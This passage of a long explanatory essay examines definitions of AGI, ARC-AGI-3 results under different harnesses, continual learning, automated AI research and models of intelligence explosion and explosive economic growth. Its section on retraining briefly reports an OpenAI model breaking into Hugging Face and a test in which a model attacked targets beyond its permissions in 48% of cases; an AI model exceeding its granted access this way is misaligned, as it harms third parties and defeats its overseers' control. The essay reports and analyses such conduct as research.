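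*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. An 80-year-old doctor may take months to get used to new software and still diagnose illnesses that puzzle younger colleagues. By Chollet's definition, her diagnoses show how well she learned in the past, but most patients would call her intelligent now.

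His definition also doesn't specify who decides what the system should learn. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes it as applying whether or not a system sets its own goals. A machine that learned every skill at human speed could qualify even if a teacher chose every lesson.

Other definitions treat learning as one requirement among many. In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues include learning new skills among the tasks a general system should perform, and regard it as a prerequisite for generality. A chatbot that performed at the 90th percentile of skilled adults on everything its makers had trained it to do, but could not learn a new task, would not meet their standard.

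Hendrycks and colleagues split learning between two of their ten abilities. They count adapting within a session as part of on-the-spot reasoning, and keeping new information as long-term memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero. None of the ten abilities covers choosing what to learn, so a system could score 100 without ever looking for something to study.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation's first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles in which the player infers a rule from a few examples. The foundation believes that training eventually prepared models for these puzzles. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think worked on some of them, it correctly translated the numbers in the grid into colours, although nobody had told it the code or the name of the test. High scores therefore became weaker evidence that a model could learn something new.

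ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small video games instead. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, describes 135 games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven controls, including an undo button. The player isn't told the rules or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers assumed only basic knowledge, such as the fact that objects don't vanish for no reason.

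The score for a level is the square of the ratio of human moves to machine moves. If the human baseline is 10 moves, a machine that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Only moves count, so a machine can think for an hour before each one without lowering its score.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that a typical person can. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for each level is roughly the median result among the people who completed it, so it excludes everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

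### Astra's two scores

In March, the best score from a leading AI model was 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two sets of results for the new model, at several settings for how much it reasons before each move.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
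| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns come from the same model, run with different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and controls what it can see of its own past. With the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed. It also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the record when it gets too long.

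OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Turning on both features raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Without them, the model had to work out the game again after every move, and it could no longer see its oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record holds only about 40 pictures.

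Neither company reported how much each feature contributed. Summarising the record seems to matter a lot, because Astra still scored 96.7% with its reasoning switched off (bottom row of the table), when it should have had little private reasoning to keep.

The standard harness is fairer for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

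The provider adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, since the human testers, like Astra with the adapter, could remember their reasoning between moves. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more moves than people, even in games the machines solved, and acknowledged that Astra had passed human parity on this measure. It still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

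### What kind of learning the test measures

ARC-AGI-3 measures adaptation within a session. A player has to learn a game's rules and carry them from one level to the next, but the harness keeps notes only until the game ends. Brian Hopkins and Mike Gualtieri, analysts at the research firm Forrester, classified Astra as an early form of competent AGI partly because it learns. According to the Spanish-language news site Diario TI, they conceded that the learning they observed was limited to one session.

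The foundation also lists goal-setting among the abilities it tests. The standard instructions tell the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, so the model must discover what counts as winning. Working that out without an explanation of the game is a real achievement, but someone else still decided that the model should play it.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its previous contest, equates efficiency in moves with efficiency in learning. That holds only for experience gained inside the game. Chollet's definition also takes into account the knowledge and experience a player starts with, and nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what Astra's training included. If it included thousands of similar games, Astra's low number of moves would be less impressive. The foundation made this kind of preparation harder by keeping most of the games private and making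 them unlike the public ones. Human players also start with prior experience, including decades of video games for some.

Move counts also leave out the cost of thinking. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

Some failures may have little to do with learning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues, according to its subtitle, that perception rather than planning determines results on the test. A model that receives the picture as a grid of numbers may struggle to see the shapes in it. The foundation disagrees, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game with a harness from Duke University. But that harness let the model run its own code on the record of the game, which could well have helped it both see and plan.

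### The argument from fixed weights

When OpenAI launched Astra, it quoted Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, who praised "how efficiently it learns" to solve new environments. About five weeks earlier, two researchers at the University of Sydney had argued that models of this kind learn nothing when people use them. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, were replying to a remark by OpenAI's chief executive. Their argument has four steps:

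1. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The weights do not change while people use the model.
2. Using the model therefore cannot teach it anything. OpenAI's model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July was the same afterwards as before.
3. Making a model more intelligent requires another training run, which people start, using data that people have selected.
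4. Today's AI therefore cannot improve itself, and the singularity requires a machine that does.

The first step is correct for the chatbots and agents most people use. The second depends on whether "it" means the weights or the whole system, including what the system stores.

Turing had already considered the apparent paradox that a machine can learn even though its rules of operation describe everything it will ever do. He answered that learning changes less fundamental rules, which hold only for a time, and he compared this to the US Constitution. Congress can pass and repeal laws for decades without amending it. Similarly, a model with fixed weights can write down a new rule, read it the next day and act differently.

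The accounting system could learn about the odd invoices by writing "this supplier prints the tax at the top" in a file and reading the file at the start of each session. Its weights would never change, but the company would no longer have to correct it. By any ordinary standard, the system would have learned something and kept it.

Notes have limits. A person who can't form new memories could manage a supplier list with a good notebook, but couldn't learn the violin that way, because violinists can't write down most of what they learn. Astra's results show a similar loss. At the maximum reasoning setting, it scored 36 points lower when it had to rely on the notes it chose to write than when the provider adapter preserved its reasoning and managed the record.

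### Long contexts and retraining

A company could also keep the entire record of a system's work in its context, the text a model can process at one time. This preserves more than notes do, but a year's record is enormous and the model has to process it repeatedly. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as a workaround that hides a missing ability. They suggest that a real solution might be an extra module whose weights keep adjusting to the system's experience.

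Retraining changes the weights themselves. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked targets outside its permission in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI did not say how much of the improvement came from training on the incident. OpenAI passed the lesson to the next model only because its staff noticed the problem, decided it mattered and measured the result. This supports Riemer and Peter's third step. One model's experience can improve its successor, but so far people have directed most of the process.

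If companies retrained their models every night on the day's work, the distinction between training and use would hardly matter to a customer. An accounting system that got an invoice wrong on Monday would get it right on Tuesday. This would be continual learning, but not self-directed learning if engineers decided which mistakes to include in the training data.

### Models whose weights change

Some experimental systems do change their weights while they work. In 2024, competitors in the foundation's contest on the first ARC-AGI puzzles made large gains with test-time training, in which software briefly trains the model on the examples in each new puzzle before it answers. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this method reached 53.5% on the private puzzles. The winner of the 2020 contest, which searched through combinations of hand-written operations, scored about 20%. Test-time training usually discards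 the changes after each puzzle, so what the model learns from one puzzle does not carry over to the next.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT tried to make the changes last. Their model reads a passage, writes study material about it and trains on that material. It then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone. But as it studied more passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones.

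Researchers call this problem catastrophic forgetting, and it is a major reason continual learning is difficult. A neural network stores everything in the same weights, so a change that improves its knowledge of one subject can damage its knowledge of another. The MIT model also learned only the material the researchers gave it, although it determined how to study that material.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed a more ambitious approach in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argued that AI trained mainly on human data is nearing the limits of what it can learn from that data, and that future agents should learn from a continuous stream of their own experience lasting months or years. Their feedback would come from results in the world, such as a student's exam marks or a patient's heart rate.

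Their example of early progress was AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then produced another 100 million by working with proof-checking software. This is strong evidence that a system can learn a great deal without human examples. It is weaker evidence about learning on the job, because few jobs have anything like a proof checker to provide immediate, exact feedback.

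Silver and Sutton would agree with Riemer and Peter that chatbots mostly carry little from one conversation to the next, but regard continual learning as an engineering problem. Riemer and Peter, who described the systems of July 2026, said that human learning is inseparable from having a living body with needs. Experiments so far support Silver and Sutton's view that weights can change in use, but none shows a system that learns a wide range of skills over months, remembers them and decides what to learn next.

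### Does the work milestone already require it?

Most people learn a large part of their job by doing it. A new hospital receptionist finds out within weeks which clinics always run late and which patients need a reminder. No training course covers this, so a machine that does the job well must get the information some other way. If machines can do most jobs, it seems they must be able to learn on the job.

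But a machine can get the same result in other ways. The outgoing receptionist could write down what she knows, or engineers could train the machine on a year of the hospital's records. Once one machine has learned something, a company can also copy that knowledge to a million others, whereas a medical school has to teach every new doctor separately.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes automation that works this way. In the foundation's view, reasoning models can automate a field if their training covers it well enough and there is an exact measure of whether an answer is right. Extending them to another field is expensive because people have to collect the knowledge and build the checks, so companies start where the investment will pay off. AI could reach the work milestone this way, one field at a time, although many jobs have no exact measure of success.

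The human effort involved could be large. Suppose a country has 100 million jobs and machines do 80 million of them, while five million people do nothing but teach the machines. Machines would be doing most of the work, but they would depend completely on teaching that they could not do themselves.

Suppose the teachers all resign, and each year 8% of the work that machines can do changes so much that they can no longer do it. The machines' share of the work would fall from 80% to about 53% after five years and 49% after six. The country would then have dropped back below the milestone, even though no machine had got worse.

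The answer depends on the kind of learning and on how long the machine must keep meeting the milestone. Almost any job requires adapting within a session, because no two working days are the same. Most jobs also require a system to keep what it learned, though notes and regular retraining may often be enough. Few jobs other than research require workers to choose what to learn. Machines generally need to choose what they learn only if they must keep doing most work, including new kinds, with no people to teach them.

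### The case for requiring it

The best reason to include self-directed learning in a definition of AGI is that it is hard to fake. A company can train a model for a test it knows, as the foundation believes happened with its first two tests, but it cannot easily prepare a model for skills that nobody has chosen yet. A system that found and corrected its own weaknesses would also keep working after its makers moved on to another project.

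Requiring self-directed learning makes more sense for the singularity than for a single milestone. If every improvement depends on people choosing the data and starting the training, those people limit how fast progress can go. However, AI that builds its own successors might remove this limit even if no individual model learned anything while in use.

### The case against

A customer who needs a contract translated does not care how the translator learned French. A machine with every skill that people use at work would start to transform the economy immediately, even if it had stopped learning, and it would be strange to deny on that ground that it was generally intelligent. Requiring self-directed learning could therefore delay the announcement of AGI until long after its effects had begun.

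Companies may also have good reasons to build machines that don't direct their own learning. Safety testers examine a model before its release, and their results remain valid as long as the model doesn't change. A model that changes every day may develop faults that nobody has tested for. A hospital might reasonably prefer a diagnostic system that stays fixed until a regulator approves an update. Under a strict definition, that system would fail to qualify as an AGI because of its owner's decision, even if it were able to learn.

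A test can avoid this problem by measuring the ability while leaving the owner free to switch that ability off. An employer could give two copies of a system the same unfamiliar job for three months and tell the makers not to modify either. One copy keeps everything it stores, while the other is reset to its original state every night. If the first copy's error rate falls from 12% to 3% and the second's stays at 12%, the difference shows how much the system learned and kept. To test whether it can also direct its learning, the employer could change the job in the second month without telling either copy, and see whether the first detects the new gaps in its knowledge.

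## Does AI that automates AI research meet the definition?

A company whose AI systems did all of its AI research would have automated only a few thousand jobs, far less than most economically useful work. Several authors still treat automated AI research as the decisive point, because machines could then improve machines without waiting for people. Whether this would start the intelligence explosion Good predicted depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

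### Why AI research might come first

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies may well automate AI research before most other work. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper notes that AI research happens mostly on computers and that many of its results are easy to measure, such as whether a change makes a program train faster. AI companies also know AI research better than other kinds of work, and automating it would put them ahead of their competitors.

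A company can also put a new model to work on its successor almost immediately. Better chips help engineers design better chips too, but building the factories takes years. Software is also easy to copy. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as current systems, a single leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

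In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a broader milestone called PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is AI that could do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He thought such AI could be narrower than an AGI and still change history. PASTA may be harder to reach than automated AI research because it covers fields such as medicine and chemistry, which require physical experiments. It also doesn't depend on a feedback loop, since a system that never improved itself could still speed up the search for new drugs.

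The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, divides the automation of AI research into stages. An automated coder could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. An automated researcher could also replace the people who choose the experiments and interpret the results. A company with only an automated coder could run many more experiments, but people would still have to choose them, and they may learn less from a hundred badly chosen experiments than from one good one.

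### The growth equation

A simple equation shows what would have to happen next. Let A be the ability of AI systems, and suppose that its rate of increase depends on its current level:

dA/dt = cA^(1+b)

The left side is the amount by which A rises per year, and c is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, cA^b, so everything depends on b:

- If b is below zero, the growth rate falls as A rises. Ability keeps increasing, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
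- If b is zero, the growth rate is constant. Ability grows exponentially, and every doubling takes the same time.
- If b is above zero, the growth rate rises with A, and each doubling takes less time than the last.

When b is above zero, the equation reaches infinity at a definite date, which takes three steps to find:

1. Put everything that involves A on one side: dA / A^(1+b) = c dt.
2. Add up both sides from the start, when ability is A₀, to time t: (A₀^(−b) − A^(−b)) / b = ct.
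3. Let A grow without limit. The term A^(−b) shrinks to zero, which leaves t = 1 / (b × c × A₀^b).

The initial growth rate is c × A₀^b, so the date is 1 divided by the product of b and that rate. In an invented example, ability starts at 1 and initially grows at 50% a year.

| Year | b = −0.5 | b = 0 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
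| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

With b at 0.5, the first doubling takes 14 months and each later one takes 71% as long as the one before. The times shrink so quickly that an unlimited number of doublings fit into four years, so the equation must stop applying before year 4.

After a year, someone measuring ability with an error of 10% could not tell which of the three columns matched events, although two years later the differences would be obvious.

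### What must hold for progress to speed up

Two forces determine b. More research effort produces more improvements, but improvements also get harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones that includes both:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

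Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company needs half as much computing to train an equally good model. R is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding effort helps, and is below 1 if, for example, researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that the same computers can run twice as many of them whenever efficiency doubles. Research effort then rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A turns the right side into A^(1+λ−β), apart from a constant, so b equals λ − β. Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra research effort more than offsets the rising difficulty.

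Researchers usually express this as the "returns to research effort", r, which is λ divided by β. During steady growth, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If r is 1.5, doubling the effort eventually doubles efficiency 1.5 times, which lets the company double its number of researchers 1.5 times, and progress speeds up. If r is 0.5, doubling the effort brings only half a doubling of efficiency, and progress slows. The dividing line is r = 1, where b is zero.

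Chan and colleagues cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data to estimate r at between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r stayed that high after full automation, progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months, provided nothing else slowed it down. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited and the models simple. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has needed more and more research effort.

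A value of r above 1 does not by itself give a date. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 and b is 0.2. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, r is still 1.5 but b is only 0.1. If efficiency starts out growing at a rate that would triple it in a year, the equation has it reaching infinity after about four and a half years in the first case and about nine in the second.

### Weak and strong singularity

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) uses this kind of equation to distinguish two definitions of the singularity. The weak definition is a capability threshold, met when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. The strong definition describes a process in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time.

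A weak singularity can happen at any value of b. Sandberg's linear takeover, in which machines gain the same amount each year, is the case where b is −1. In the invented example, if the human level is 4, machines reach it in year 2 when b is 0.5. When b is −0.5, they still reach it in year 4, even though their growth is slowing.

Kendiukhov prefers the strong definition because it avoids arguments about where the human level lies. A quantity that grows towards infinity passes every level, so a strong singularity implies a weak one. But Kendiukhov accepts that no machine can be infinitely intelligent, so the most anyone could observe is growth that follows such an equation for a while. The implication also holds only for whatever A measures. Kendiukhov used processor performance, and conceded that a computer with as much processing power as a brain would not automatically be as intelligent.

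In Kendiukhov's main model, people design AI at first. Their intelligence is constant, so AI's intelligence grows exponentially. Once AI matches people, it takes over the design work and its growth follows dA/dt = kA², where A is its intelligence and k is a constant. Kendiukhov assumed that processors double in performance every 18 months and that a human brain is 100 times as powerful as a computer. Under these assumptions, AI matches people after ten years and its intelligence becomes infinite just over two years later, which puts the singularity around 2030. Kendiukhov called this a lower bound, and the model doesn't account for improvements getting harder to find.

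Progress can accelerate forever without producing a strong singularity. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A instead of with A itself, progress keeps speeding up but never becomes infinite in finite time.

In Kendiukhov's simulations with random shocks, explosive growth began at very different times, for example after 26, 85 or 180 periods, and sometimes did not begin within the 200 periods simulated. Large shocks also made explosive growth look exponential, which would make it harder to recognise early.

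Authors often mean different things by "intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, which is Kendiukhov's strong singularity. Chan and colleagues mean a speed-up that compresses years of progress into months or less, which could happen even if growth later slowed. Chalmers's example of a hundredfold gain in 49 generations needs no acceleration, since with one generation per year it would take 49 years at a constant growth rate.

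### How much of AI research machines do

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a measure of its own progress. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index grades research tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

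In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no area at AL5. Mint puts Claude's share at less than 1% in February, while GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of Chan and colleagues' paper, puts it at 1% in March.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks drawn from samples of its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so Anthropic was using its own product to judge how much that product does. Outsiders can't check the ratings without seeing the records, but they would probably still show a steep rise since the spring even with a fair amount of error.

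The share of work that AI leads also does not measure how much faster research goes. If the 26% is a share of working time, and AI reduced that time to zero while the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Assistance with the other tasks would raise this figure, and time spent checking the AI's work would lower it.

Anthropic has a separate test based on results, which is whether AI has produced a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. On the same simple assumptions, AI would have to eliminate half of all research time to double the pace. Sarma and colleagues suggest the same level as a warning sign, writing that forecasters who expect AGI to take a long time should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research.

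A doubled pace would still not prove that b is above zero. A company could double its pace once, by giving every researcher an excellent assistant, and then continue at the new speed or slow down again as discoveries got harder. It could also double its pace by buying more computers. Tom's Hardware criticised Anthropic's June report on AI-assisted research for not separating gains due to the feedback loop from gains due to computing power, data and human-led research.

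That report, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and offered internal company evidence instead. On a test of making training code run faster, Anthropic's models went from a threefold speed-up in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. In 64% of 129 cases in another test, a model proposed a better next step than the human researcher had. But Anthropic had chosen those cases because the researcher's decision left room for improvement, so the result doesn't show that the model has better judgement in general.

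OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction to complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The company says people still set its research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to intervene. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The name "intern" seems fair, since an intern can do useful work for days on tasks that someone else chooses.

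Nearly all of these figures come from companies describing their own products, and surveying their staff has not solved this problem. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's earlier assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked a possible large speed-up before full automation. The US think tank IFP finds empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research, but says the size of the resulting acceleration is less well understood.

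### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. They found that the index rises by about 6.5 points whenever algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 6.5 points also raise research effort by a factor of at least 2.7, or roughly 15% per point. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

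They then estimated how much each point has raised productivity so far. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In April 2026, Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos Preview reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have produced a gain of about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself.

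The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think staff overestimated their gains, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so a laboratory whose staff become twice as productive does not do twice as much research.

The required 15% could also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that r is about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year, but a higher r would lower the requirement.

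| Returns to research effort (r) | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15% |
| 1.2 | 13% |
| 1.5 | 10% |
| 1.9 | 8% |

At 1.9, the top of the range Chan and colleagues cite, the fourfold gain would be slightly more than enough. The twofold gain would fall short in every row. Combining figures from two papers is crude, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on quantities that nobody outside the companies can measure well.

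Averaging over 16 points may also hide recent changes. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points added about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the gain per point is rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Chan and colleagues agree that AI companies have not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably getting close.

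To settle the matter, companies would have to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, but the size of that share can't be calculated from its growth without a starting figure.

### Where the loop could stall

A positive feedback loop does not necessarily lead to runaway growth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that better performance on general tasks may not improve the activities that limit research progress, and that more research may not produce better systems. Even if both stages work, the loop "supplies no growth law by itself".

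The computing needed for experiments is one likely obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Chan and colleagues write that if larger models need proportionally larger experiments, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone cannot produce an explosion. They consider the question open because researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones.

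Training also takes time, currently three months or more for some models. Even if a million automated researchers finished a design in an afternoon, they would have to wait for the model to train, unless they could improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch.

Any part of the work that AI doesn't speed up will also limit the whole. Suppose two processes each use half the computing needed to build a model, and AI makes only one of them more efficient. A tenfold improvement in that process cuts the total by 45%, and no improvement can cut it by more than half. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the neglected part dominates. The Decoder reported that human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

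Acceleration could also stay narrow. AI might become extremely good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check every result, but improve little at work that is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. If acceleration stayed narrow, b would be above zero for one kind of ability, and Good's prediction that machines would leave human intelligence far behind would be only partly true.

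### A laboratory's loop and a machine that improves itself

Press reports often describe recursive self-improvement as something a single machine does. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary defines it as "an AI system capable of improving itself with little to no help from humans". In AI companies today, staff still direct the research that improves the models, and each round produces a new model rather than one that has improved itself.

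*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole research system, including the processes that test, train and deploy new models. In this account, the self-improvement loop can be almost closed even if many people take part, as long as they assess and use the AI's contributions efficiently. A manager who spends a minute approving each training run barely slows the loop, but a committee that takes three months to choose the next experiment limits the pace of everything else.

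Good's argument needs a chain of machine generations, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes as one AI creating a second, the second creating a third, and so on. No machine has to rewrite its own program, but the machines must be able to do all of the design work, including deciding what to try next. If people have to do any of that work, they will eventually delay the process.

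A laboratory in which people set the research goals is therefore not yet what Good described, even if AI writes all of its code. Its research could still speed up, because Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds the number of human researchers constant and does not require it to be zero. Full automation could also come without acceleration.

| | Progress speeds up by itself | Progress does not speed up by itself |
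|---|---|---|
| People still do necessary research | Acceleration before full automation | The situation in 2026, on Cunningham and colleagues' estimate |
| Machines do all the research | The explosion Good predicted | Fully automated research with steady or fading progress |

Automated AI research would also change what it means for a machine to direct its own learning. At AL5, an AI system would identify a problem, decide what work was needed, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without people. If AI reached that level across a whole laboratory, people would no longer choose what the next model learned. The series of models would then be directing its own learning, even if each model's weights stayed fixed.

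## Would reaching the work milestone make economic growth explode?

Machines that could do most paid work would probably make the world much richer, but growth would not necessarily explode. In one simple model, making 95% of tasks free raises output at most 400-fold, because people still have to do the other 5%. Whether growth has a limit depends on how essential the remaining human work is and how fast the economy can build more machines.

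### What economists mean by a singularity

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, define the technological singularity as a state in which the global economy and civilisation no longer need human input. Its threshold is transformative AI (TAI), which would let "unaided machines" do every economically valuable task better than people. This is close to the strict AI Impacts wording of HLMI, but without the condition on cost. They add that TAI would automate all labour only "if implemented", so machines could reach the threshold while the economy still needed human input.

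Other economists define these terms by growth. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) calls AI transformative if it makes machines such a close substitute for workers that building more machines can drive growth on its own. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) dates the singularity to when the economy starts growing by more than 20% a year. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines "explosive growth" as the world economy growing by at least 30% a year. An economy doubles in 35 years if it grows at 2% a year, in just under four years at 20%, and in about two and a half years at 30%.

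An economy could meet one definition of the singularity without meeting another. If machines ran everything and their owners chose not to build more, the economy would need no human input and might not grow at all.

### From complements to substitutes

Growiec and Prettner expect faster growth because TAI would change the relationship between machines and workers. At present the two are mostly complements. A haulage firm with ten drivers gains little from an eleventh lorry. It can buy more lorries, but it can't manufacture drivers, so the number of drivers limits its output. For the same reason, rich countries have had to grow by making each worker more productive, which they have done at about 2% a year.

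If lorries drive themselves, an eleventh lorry carries as much as the tenth, and its profit helps pay for a twelfth. Machines then substitute for drivers, and the firm can add machines as fast as it can pay for them, which it can't do with drivers.

Economists measure this relationship with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. The inputs are complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. If it is infinite, they are perfect substitutes, and a fixed number of machines can always replace a worker. Trammell and Korinek put the current elasticity between machines and workers at no more than 1.

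Under perfect substitution, output can keep growing even without new inventions. To use made-up numbers, if each machine produces enough in a year to pay for half a new machine, its owner reinvests half of that, and 5% of machines wear out, the number of machines grows by 20% a year (0.5 × 0.5 − 0.05). Output eventually grows at the same rate.

If inventors also make machines 10% more productive every year, annual growth rises to 60% after ten years and about 163% after twenty. The growth rate rises forever in this model, but output never becomes infinite.

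Growiec and Prettner's own forecast is more modest: growth will rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates. They estimate that this rate has historically been 20–30% a year, about ten times the growth rate of world output. They consider infinite output physically impossible, but assume energy and other hardware will not limit growth.

Natural resources would slow growth less than many people expect. Trammell and Korinek note that resources earn less than 5% of income. In their model, if technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by 1.5% a year when machines earn a third of income, and by 20% a year when machines earn 95% and land earns the rest. In the second case, land still prevents the growth rate from rising forever, and it could limit growth much more later.

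### If machines can do 95% of tasks

Growiec and Prettner's threshold requires machines to do every task, while the one in OpenAI's Charter requires them to do only most work. This difference can matter a lot in a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which Trammell and Korinek review.

In a hypothetical economy with 100 equally important tasks and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of each task, which is 100 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. If the amount of one task is far below the others, its reciprocal is large, which keeps output low. If every amount starts at 1, output also starts at 1.

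1. Machines make 95 tasks free and unlimited, so the reciprocals of those tasks fall to zero.
2. The other five tasks stay at 1. Their reciprocals add up to 5, so output is 100 ÷ 5 = 20.
3. All the workers from the 95 automated tasks move to the other five. Each of these now has 20 times as many workers and a reciprocal of 0.05. The sum is 0.25, so output is 100 ÷ 0.25 = 400.

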